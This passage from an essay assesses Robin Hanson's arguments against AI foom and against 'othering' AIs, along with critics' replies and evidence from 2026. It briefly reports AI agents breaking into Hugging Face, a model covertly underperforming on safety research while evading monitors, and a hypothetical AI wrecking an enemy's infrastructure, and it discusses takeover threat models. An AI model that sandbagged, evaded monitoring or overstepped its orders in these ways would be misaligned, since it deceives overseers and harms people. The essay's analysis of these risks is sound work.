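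Large language models provided some evidence for each side. In Overcoming Bias' *Foom Update*, Hanson noted that the new systems had done practically no self-improvement and that the best were not much better than the second and third best, but he granted that architecture seemed to have a substantial effect on how well they worked. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores the side predictions that he and Yudkowsky made during their debate and puts Hanson slightly ahead, though the result ranges from a draw to a clear win for him depending on how the topics are weighted. This supports his habit of relying on ideas that have predicted well before, but it is weaker evidence about foom itself, which neither man expected to have happened yet.

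### Growth modes

Hanson also has a positive reason to expect warning. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, he divides economic history into eras, or growth modes, each with a roughly steady rate of growth. The approximate figures are:

| Growth mode | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 250 times |
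| Industry | 15 years | 67 times |

If the next speed-up is between the last two in size, the economy will double every three weeks to three months. The estimate that the change itself would take a decade also follows the earlier pattern. The industrial revolution took a century or two, well under the thousand years the farming economy took to double. If the next transition also fits within one doubling of today's economy, it would take less than fifteen years. Hanson told Shapira that the transition "wouldn't happen on one weekend", and that people who track world growth would see it building over perhaps five years.

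This argument relies heavily on only two speed-ups. Hanson also concedes, in *AI risk, again*, that the human, farming and industrial revolutions each probably came from a single underlying innovation, which seems to suggest that progress can come in large lumps. He replies that these were the three biggest innovations in human history, and that large parts of the world grew together each time.

Shapira's main complaint in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* is that he can't tell when this kind of extrapolation is allowed. He imagines someone asking whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would wipe out humanity. People would answer by working out what the blast does, not by looking up how long past economic transitions took. Shapira suspects that people always need a mechanism like this first, and use a trend only when it roughly matches the mechanism.

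Hanson answered that Shapira called his rates arbitrary but offered no other way to estimate them, only an appeal to uncertainty. Shapira replied that some fairly simple AI designs are extremely good at planning, and that he saw no reason why the path from today's systems to one of them should be long. That reply still doesn't give an estimate, whereas Hanson has numbers. But Shapira is right that choosing which numbers to extrapolate takes a theory. For the period before humans, for example, Hanson switches from the size of the economy to the size of animal brains, and he told Shapira this was simply the best measure he could find.

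The claim that the world grows together also depends on who counts as part of the world. Shapira points out that apes and tigers took no part in the growth of the human economy, and that humans drove the Tasmanian tiger to extinction in 1936. A tiger that noticed the industrial revolution would have had only decades to respond, while its species needs hundreds of thousands of years to adapt. Hanson replied that humans, unlike other species, have people to monitor threats and coordinate a defense. He would watch the share of jobs that AIs take, but Shapira expects that share to change too late to be a useful warning.

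Other economists now take explosive growth seriously, though usually in milder forms than Hanson does. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his paper, the Stanford economist Charles I. Jones (2026) compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Tasks that people still do slowly limit the gains from tasks that machines do fast. If AI eventually takes over nearly all tasks, Jones thinks American growth per person could rise from its usual 2 percent a year to more than 5. At 5 percent, incomes double in about fourteen years. An economy that doubled every two months, which is about what Hanson expects, would grow 64-fold in a year. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, reports a shorter timetable from the economist Anton Korinek, who warns that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years.

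Hanson expects a far wilder future than Jones does, and doubts only that a single project will control it. Jones's point about weak links supports that doubt, because a single AI trying to outgrow everyone else would have to fix every bottleneck itself, including the supply of chips and electricity.

### The six steps in late 2026

There is now evidence on nearly every step of Hanson's list, and it doesn't all point the same way.

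Progress has clearly sped up. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's published figures on its own models that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, though standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post with the data, OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

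In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether AIs can find a far faster method by themselves. It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. For now, these results look more like Hanson's fast progress than like foom, though a test of one method can't rule out a different result from the next generation of models.

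The evidence on secrecy supports Hanson more strongly. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked the new Google model third, behind one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Another Google model had held first place three weeks earlier. Such a brief lead is a poor basis for overtaking the world. However, the ranking covers only models that outsiders can test, and a foom would presumably begin with one that they can't.

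Hanson's doubts about agency have not held up well. AI agents are in routine use, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July showed that such agents can pursue aims nobody assigned them. In a 2023 comment on the same Effective Altruism Forum linkpost, Geoffrey Miller objected that Hanson treats AIs either as controllable tools or as full agents with interests of their own. Miller worried about AIs in between, which he compared to the henchmen in crime films, who are strong and fairly independent but bad at following the spirit of an order. In his example, which doesn't require foom, a government in a crisis tells such an AI to weaken an enemy, and the AI shuts down the enemy's power plants, dams and airports within hours.

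Hanson's assumption that owners will notice changes in their AIs also looks weaker now. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety research, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it. A drop in effort is much easier to miss than a takeover, but Hanson's argument depends on owners catching changes while they are still small.

Suppose a critic treats the steps about agency, goals and oversight as certain. That leaves the faster method, its breadth and its secrecy. If each is given an invented probability of 40 percent, the combined probability is about 6 percent. To bring it below 1 percent, the three would have to average less than about 22 percent. If breadth simply comes with the method, as Grilo suggested, the method and its secrecy would have to average less than 10 percent. Hanson could defend figures that low, particularly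 for secrecy. But his case would then depend almost entirely on lumpiness and leaks, whereas the essay relies on six separate doubts.

Some people who still expect foom think it will come from a different kind of AI than today's models. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that intelligence has a simple core that nobody has discovered yet, and that AI built on it would need very little research to go from unimpressive to far beyond human. The takeoff would be sharp and confined to one project even without self-improvement. The AI would never have been on sale, so the customers and rival suppliers in Hanson's argument would play no part. The view is coherent, but nothing observed so far, including close competition among language models, can count against it, so it is hard to say how likely it is.

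Shapira's case for doom no longer relies heavily on foom. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, a 2026 podcast episode, he still puts the chance of doom at 50 percent but the chance of foom at only 10 percent. Even if every foom ended in doom, at least four-fifths of the danger he sees would come from slower routes, which Hanson's six doubts don't address.

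## Is AI worry a fear of descendants with different values?

To people who fear AI even without foom, Hanson replies that they have the same reason to fear their own great-grandchildren. He argues for this in his April 2023 blog post from three premises:

1. Human culture is very plastic, as anthropologists have shown in detail.
2. Over the past 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at roughly the pace of technology and the economy.
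3. That pace will probably rise more than fifty-fold in the next century or so.

Hanson concludes that our descendants will soon hold very different values and will be "unaligned" with us, even if nobody builds advanced AI. At fifty times today's pace, twenty years would bring as much change as a thousand years would now. Someone aged thirty when the speed-up began would see all of that change by fifty, and the people around her would be stranger and more powerful than she was.

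Hanson sees three main differences between this future and foom. In a foom, the descendants are machines rather than biological beings. Change also comes much faster, at a speed he finds implausible. Finally, a single AI takes over instead of the whole world changing together, which makes humans who have fallen behind less likely to keep their property.

They would probably lose their lives too, which is a much larger difference. A woman whose grandchildren despise her values can still live off her savings. Hanson answers that nobody can guarantee a peaceful retirement when the descendants are human either. In a note added to the post, he asks readers how sure they are that human descendants would be less likely than AIs to kill the older generation. Many readers will be fairly sure, since today's young adults leave retirees alone. Hanson credits the law for that and expects it to restrain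 AIs too.

### How far values would drift

By Hanson's round figures for growth, the world economy has doubled about seventeen times since Aristotle, twice in the farming era and fifteen times since 1800. At today's pace, it would double 67 times in a thousand years. If every doubling changed values by the same amount, values would change about four times as much in that period as they have since Aristotle.

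But values can also change back. Hanson thinks rich societies have partly returned to the forager values their ancestors gave up when they took up farming. If values change at random, their distance from the starting point grows only with the square root of the number of changes, so fifty times as many changes move a culture about seven times as far. Our descendants could still end up very strange, but we can't tell how strange from the pace of change alone.

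The third premise is awkward for an argument that is supposed to hold without AI, because Hanson expects AI to be the most likely cause of the speed-up. He can point to other technologies that might change people, such as genetic engineering and mind-reading, but they wouldn't obviously make the economy grow fifty times faster. Ems might, though many people would count them as a kind of AI.

In an older comment under a post by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, Hanson says he doesn't see how machines that outcompete humans for jobs make value drift much worse, because humans can already express a very wide range of values. He grants that an AI could in principle hold any values, but expects early AIs to take on roles close to those of humans. Someone replied that human biology strongly biases people toward certain values and that AIs need not share this bias. If so, people who worry about future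 agents with terrible values have good reason to worry about AI in particular.

### Othering and fertile factions

In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, from May 2023, Hanson describes a forecasting study that puzzled him. The median AI expert gave a 3.9 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of prediction, gave 0.38 percent. He had heard that AI was the only one of the study's four risks on which long discussion failed to bring the two groups together. So he invited people to discuss AI risk with him, and recorded more than a dozen conversations.

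Hanson settled on one factor, othering, to explain the disagreement. He describes it as partiality, or favoring one's own side of some line of difference. People who are partial to their nation tend to think worse of foreigners' motives and to believe that "we" share some essence that "they" lack. Hanson thinks people who are partial to biological humans treat AIs the same way, expecting AIs to be selfish, deceptive and good at conspiring, and expecting a human core to limit how far our own descendants drift.

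Hanson explains this partiality through evolution. He calls a group a *fertile faction* if its success spreads its members' genes or culture. A family qualifies because helping your cousins helps copies of your own genes, but a generation doesn't, because favoring your own age group over your children leaves you with fewer descendants. Hanson suspects that evolution gave people loyalty to certain fertile factions, and that people generalized it into a rule of favoring "us" more strongly the stranger "they" seem. On this account, AI seems about as strange as anything can, so the rule produces a strong and mistaken bias against it.

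Hanson compares AIs to space settlers. If people on Earth banned emigration because settlers might one day outnumber them, the ban wouldn't help anyone's lineage, since every settler would descend from somebody now on Earth. In his August Quillette essay, he describes AIs as descendants who settle "mind-space", the range of possible minds, much as others might settle the solar system. He uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes the behavior of one's descendants, including culture. Developers are giving AIs a taste for laughter, friendship, music, law and democracy, and he expects AIs to pass these tastes on when they build new AIs.

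One weakness of the analogy is that settlers on Mars leave Earth to those who stay, while AIs use land and electricity on Earth and compete for jobs that humans hold. The argument also relies heavily on a wide definition of genes. AIs that replaced humans and kept our music would be descendants of our culture but not of our DNA. Hanson can say that culture matters more, but that is a value judgment that doesn't follow from natural selection.

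### Does the correlation show partiality?

Hanson's evidence is that people who expect AIs to have alien values also tend to expect them to change fast, to coordinate against humans and to need strict control. He thinks partiality explains this pattern, which would otherwise be puzzling.

Shared premises would explain the correlation just as well. An engineer who believes that a dam contains bad concrete will also believe that it will crack, that the cracks will spread and that the town below should move, regardless of how she feels about dams. Likewise, someone who thinks training produces AIs that only appear to have the right goals will expect deception, resistance to correction and a need for tight control. Hanson concedes that seeing differences can lead to othering, as well as the reverse, so the correlation doesn't favor his explanation over this one.

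Cases where people worry about AI without being partial to humans are more useful. According to Carlsmith, people as worried as Yudkowsky are generally happy to care about the welfare of AIs and don't mind that AI minds run on silicon. The blog post *Humble Superintelligence* (2026) says there is a significant chance that superintelligent AI will cause human extinction, but also that such an AI might be "our worthy descendants". Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, accuses effective altruists of being too open to handing the future to AI, although their movement has long been a center of worry about it.

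Some worried people fit Hanson's description. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, attacks utilitarians at AI companies who might risk human extinction for a cosmos full of blissful AIs. Partiality toward humans is clearly part of today's debate, but it alone doesn't predict well which side people take.

A reader of Hanson's May post suggested another difference between Hanson and many of his opponents. Hanson assumes that AIs will have values different from ours, while these opponents expect AIs to have nothing worth calling values, only a process that keeps optimizing. The reader gave the example of gray goo, an imagined swarm of tiny machines that do nothing but copy themselves. A person can regret a world of gray goo without being prejudiced against strange minds.

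### Three replies from the conversations

The game designer Frank Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrased and condensed three of the conversations.

The AI researcher Katja Grace separated core values from instrumental ones, which people hold as means to something else. She thought instrumental values had changed a lot over history, while core values, such as enjoying one's experiences, had changed much less. An AI, she argued, might have no core values and just make a number in a ledger go up. Hanson replied that people hardly know which of their goals are basic, and can't say whether they seek profit to win respect or the reverse. He also asked how abstract a value has to be before its loss matters. A person might accept the end of one song if hip hop survives, or the end of hip hop if music survives, and he saw no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace answered that people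 have reason to preserve whatever they do value, even without a rule for identifying it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought an average ancient Greek would get over the shock of our world and endorse much of it on reflection, including the end of slavery. Hanson listed changes that might still appall the Greek, such as neglect of the gods, disrespect for elders and greater promiscuity. Mowshowitz thought much ancient religion was practical, so people might drop a god who no longer brought benefits. He also openly defended partiality. He would be mostly fine with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC, because he thinks something about biological humans keeps their societies within a range he can accept.

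The computer scientist Scott Aaronson cared most about the speed of change. People might accept a change of one percent per generation even if it eventually led somewhere very strange, but a sudden replacement would give them little chance to influence what came next. He also distinguished wanting one's own group to dominate from wanting it to survive. That distinction weakens Hanson's case, because people can fear extinction simply because they want their group to survive, and few would call that a prejudice.

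Hanson preferred to ask whether AIs would obey the law, whatever their values. Aaronson replied with the example of a Jewish family deciding whether to return to Europe in the 1930s. A country's laws might still look acceptable, he argued, but the family would be foolish to ignore its culture, because laws and culture change together.

Lantz added his own objection that people who fear doom may worry less about where values end up than about traps along the way that no civilization can escape. Hanson himself fears one such trap, in which people around the world coordinate to prevent change, never send colonists to another star, and slowly decay inside the solar system.

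### Carlsmith's critique

Joe Carlsmith gave the fullest reply in 2024, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* He reads Hanson as arguing that worried people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder and steal, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. On this reading, Hanson holds that AIs are no more likely to do these things or to have such values, so the extra fear is arbitrary partiality.

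Carlsmith thinks the dispute depends on the middle step. Some differences justify fear. If Bob likes to murder people and you don't, you aren't a bigot for keeping him away from your children. Tolerance also requires distinctions, since anyone who thinks it is fine to own a laptop but not a slave needs to say how the two differ.

Hanson supports the middle step partly by saying that AIs will resemble us because developers will train them to fit into human jobs. Carlsmith finds this under-argued. An actor can play a kind doctor for ten years without becoming kind, and an AI might likewise fill a human role without having human values. He also doubts that legal incentives will still protect humans once AIs hold most of the hard power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) support that doubt by arguing that institutions have served people because economies and states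 needed people to take part. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens less, and this could happen without any AI plotting against anyone.

Hanson also argues that future humans will be stranger than we expect. Carlsmith supposes, for the sake of argument, that human values will drift until our descendants build a world we would find worthless even after hearing all their reasons. In that case, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to control it more. Hanson treats drift as a reason to relax about AI, but it could equally be a reason to worry about humans as well.

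Hanson likes to ask whether we're glad that the ancient Greeks failed to make us more Greek. Carlsmith points out that almost any being, even one that loved suffering, would be glad to exist instead of a being with different values. He would rather ask whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad about how we turned out. Hanson can't easily say yes, because he denies that reason had much to do with how values changed. On his account, the Greeks might still be horrified by our values after reflection, and we might still be horrified by our descendants' values.

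Carlsmith also doesn't accept that shaping future values is brainwashing. Suppose a boulder is rolling toward a button that will create Sally, and you divert it to a button that creates Bill, whose values you prefer. You haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed.

Hanson has an answer, but it isn't neutral between values. In the conversation with Grace, he preferred a civilization that spreads among the stars, however weird it becomes, to one that stays home and slowly decays. He also told Mowshowitz that a vast, uniform future without complexity would disappoint him. So he too wants the future to have certain features, but he and his critics disagree about which ones.

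A commenter thought Carlsmith had missed part of Hanson's argument, which also denies that AIs will act as a single group. Smart people could in principle gang up on everyone else, but they don't think of themselves as a team, and AIs may not either. Another commenter replied that division among AIs helps only if many of them are reliably aligned. Humans facing several hostile AIs might fare no better than humans facing one.

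Carlsmith still thinks Hanson has a point. He is uncomfortable with controlling the values of future people, and thinks those who want to align AIs should be too. In his next essay, he discusses Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, so that an extremely powerful agent with slightly wrong values would produce a worthless world. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a future without boredom, in which minds replay a single perfect experience forever. Some of Carlsmith's friends would approve of that future. If such small differences in values are enough to ruin the future, then humans also threaten one another's values, and the argument for fearing AIs gives no obvious reason to exempt humans.

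That supports Hanson, but only against people who hold the extreme version of fragility. Carlsmith expects many humans with great power would do far better than an AI that cared only about paperclips. He has since joined Anthropic, and in a December 2025 talk he discussed how human-like an AI's motivations need to be for it to be safe.

### Would voters stop progress?

Hanson fears that people will act on their discomfort. He thinks most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood them in advance, and he credits progress partly to their ignorance. Language models reduced that ignorance by giving people a vivid glimpse of a strange future. His main precedent is nuclear power, which he says the public "basically voted" against about fifty years ago.

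Readers of Aaronson's *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future* disputed that history. One blamed bankers, who may have to wait a decade for income from a reactor at a new site but only eighteen months for income from a wind turbine. He cited 2023 estimates that nuclear capacity costs $8.48 to $13.93 per watt to build, against $1.03 to $2.25 for wind. Another answered that prices depend on public support, and that France had built more than fifty reactors in about fifteen years. Public opinion may therefore have mattered partly by making reactors expensive.

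AI has so far avoided a similar fate despite being unpopular. In a 2023 survey of 20,810 American adults that Hanson cites, 69 percent appeared to support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Conti (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, describes American attitudes as ranging mostly from ambivalence to horror. Yet AI progress sped up between 2023 and 2026. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the leading laboratories to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed him, but the White House pushed back. This differs from Hanson's expectation that a frightened public would restrain AI developers.

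### Hanson's own fear of drift

Since 2024, Hanson has himself become frightened of cultural change. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarizes a talk in which he called himself "scared" and predicted "hell to pay". He argued that useful norms come more from competition between cultures than from change within one, and compared this to competition between species in biology. But the world now has far fewer distinct cultures, and less war and famine to eliminate the ones that work badly, so norms keep changing with little to correct them. Hanson (2024), in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, again denies that reason drives most of this change.

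Hanson blames drift for falling birth rates, and expects a shrinking population to stop innovation. He thinks that without radical correction the present world order will probably collapse and give way to a more adaptive successor, according to the introduction to an interview with Daniel Faggella in *A Successor Must be Adaptive*. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* also quotes Hanson as feeling "betrayed and adrift" and unable to stay loyal to his culture.

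In one way this strengthens his 2023 argument, because critics can't compare AI with a safe human future if human culture is heading for trouble anyway. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson suggests that AIs or ems might repair the damage, since cheap copying would push their wages down to subsistence and bring back harsh selection. He repeats that people should accept changes in AIs' values if they are roughly the kind and size of changes that human values would have gone through without AI, even if they happen sooner in AIs.

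But the same post undermines his third premise. He estimates that a little over half a century's worth of progress remains before innovation stops for centuries, unless AI or ems arrive first. On that estimate, a world without either would never speed up fifty-fold. Its values might still drift, but at today's pace, so nobody now alive would have to face descendants changed by a thousand years of drift.

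Hanson's hopes for AI culture also weaken his reassurance that AIs will inherit what we value. In 2023 he expected AIs to keep our laughter, law and democracy. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he hopes that capitalism will evolve more adaptive AI cultures, and warns that laws tying AIs to human culture would prevent this. But selection strong enough to fix our norms could also remove whatever isn't profitable, including the parts of our culture we most want to pass on. One reader asked why humans should want such evolution, since the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out.

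Hanson has not given up the earlier charge. On 25 September 2026 Hanson (2026) posted *Don't Other AIs*, and four days later he posted *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*. The two are consistent if he objects only to untested change and trusts markets to test AIs. Yet by October he was looking for new ways to drive cultural adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation", and he has proposed steering culture deliberately. In 2023 he had asked Grace why we shouldn't let our descendants choose what they become, but now he too would influence that choice, to make them more adaptive.

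AI might also make it possible to prevent drift. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* considers whether AIs could preserve an institution's intended values over long periods if they did every task the institution needed to survive. In the conversation with Mowshowitz, Hanson doubted that anyone could control values indefinitely, and thought that creatures whose values never changed would be poorer and less able to grow. The second point is a reason not to fix an AI's values, but it doesn't show that fixing them is impossible.
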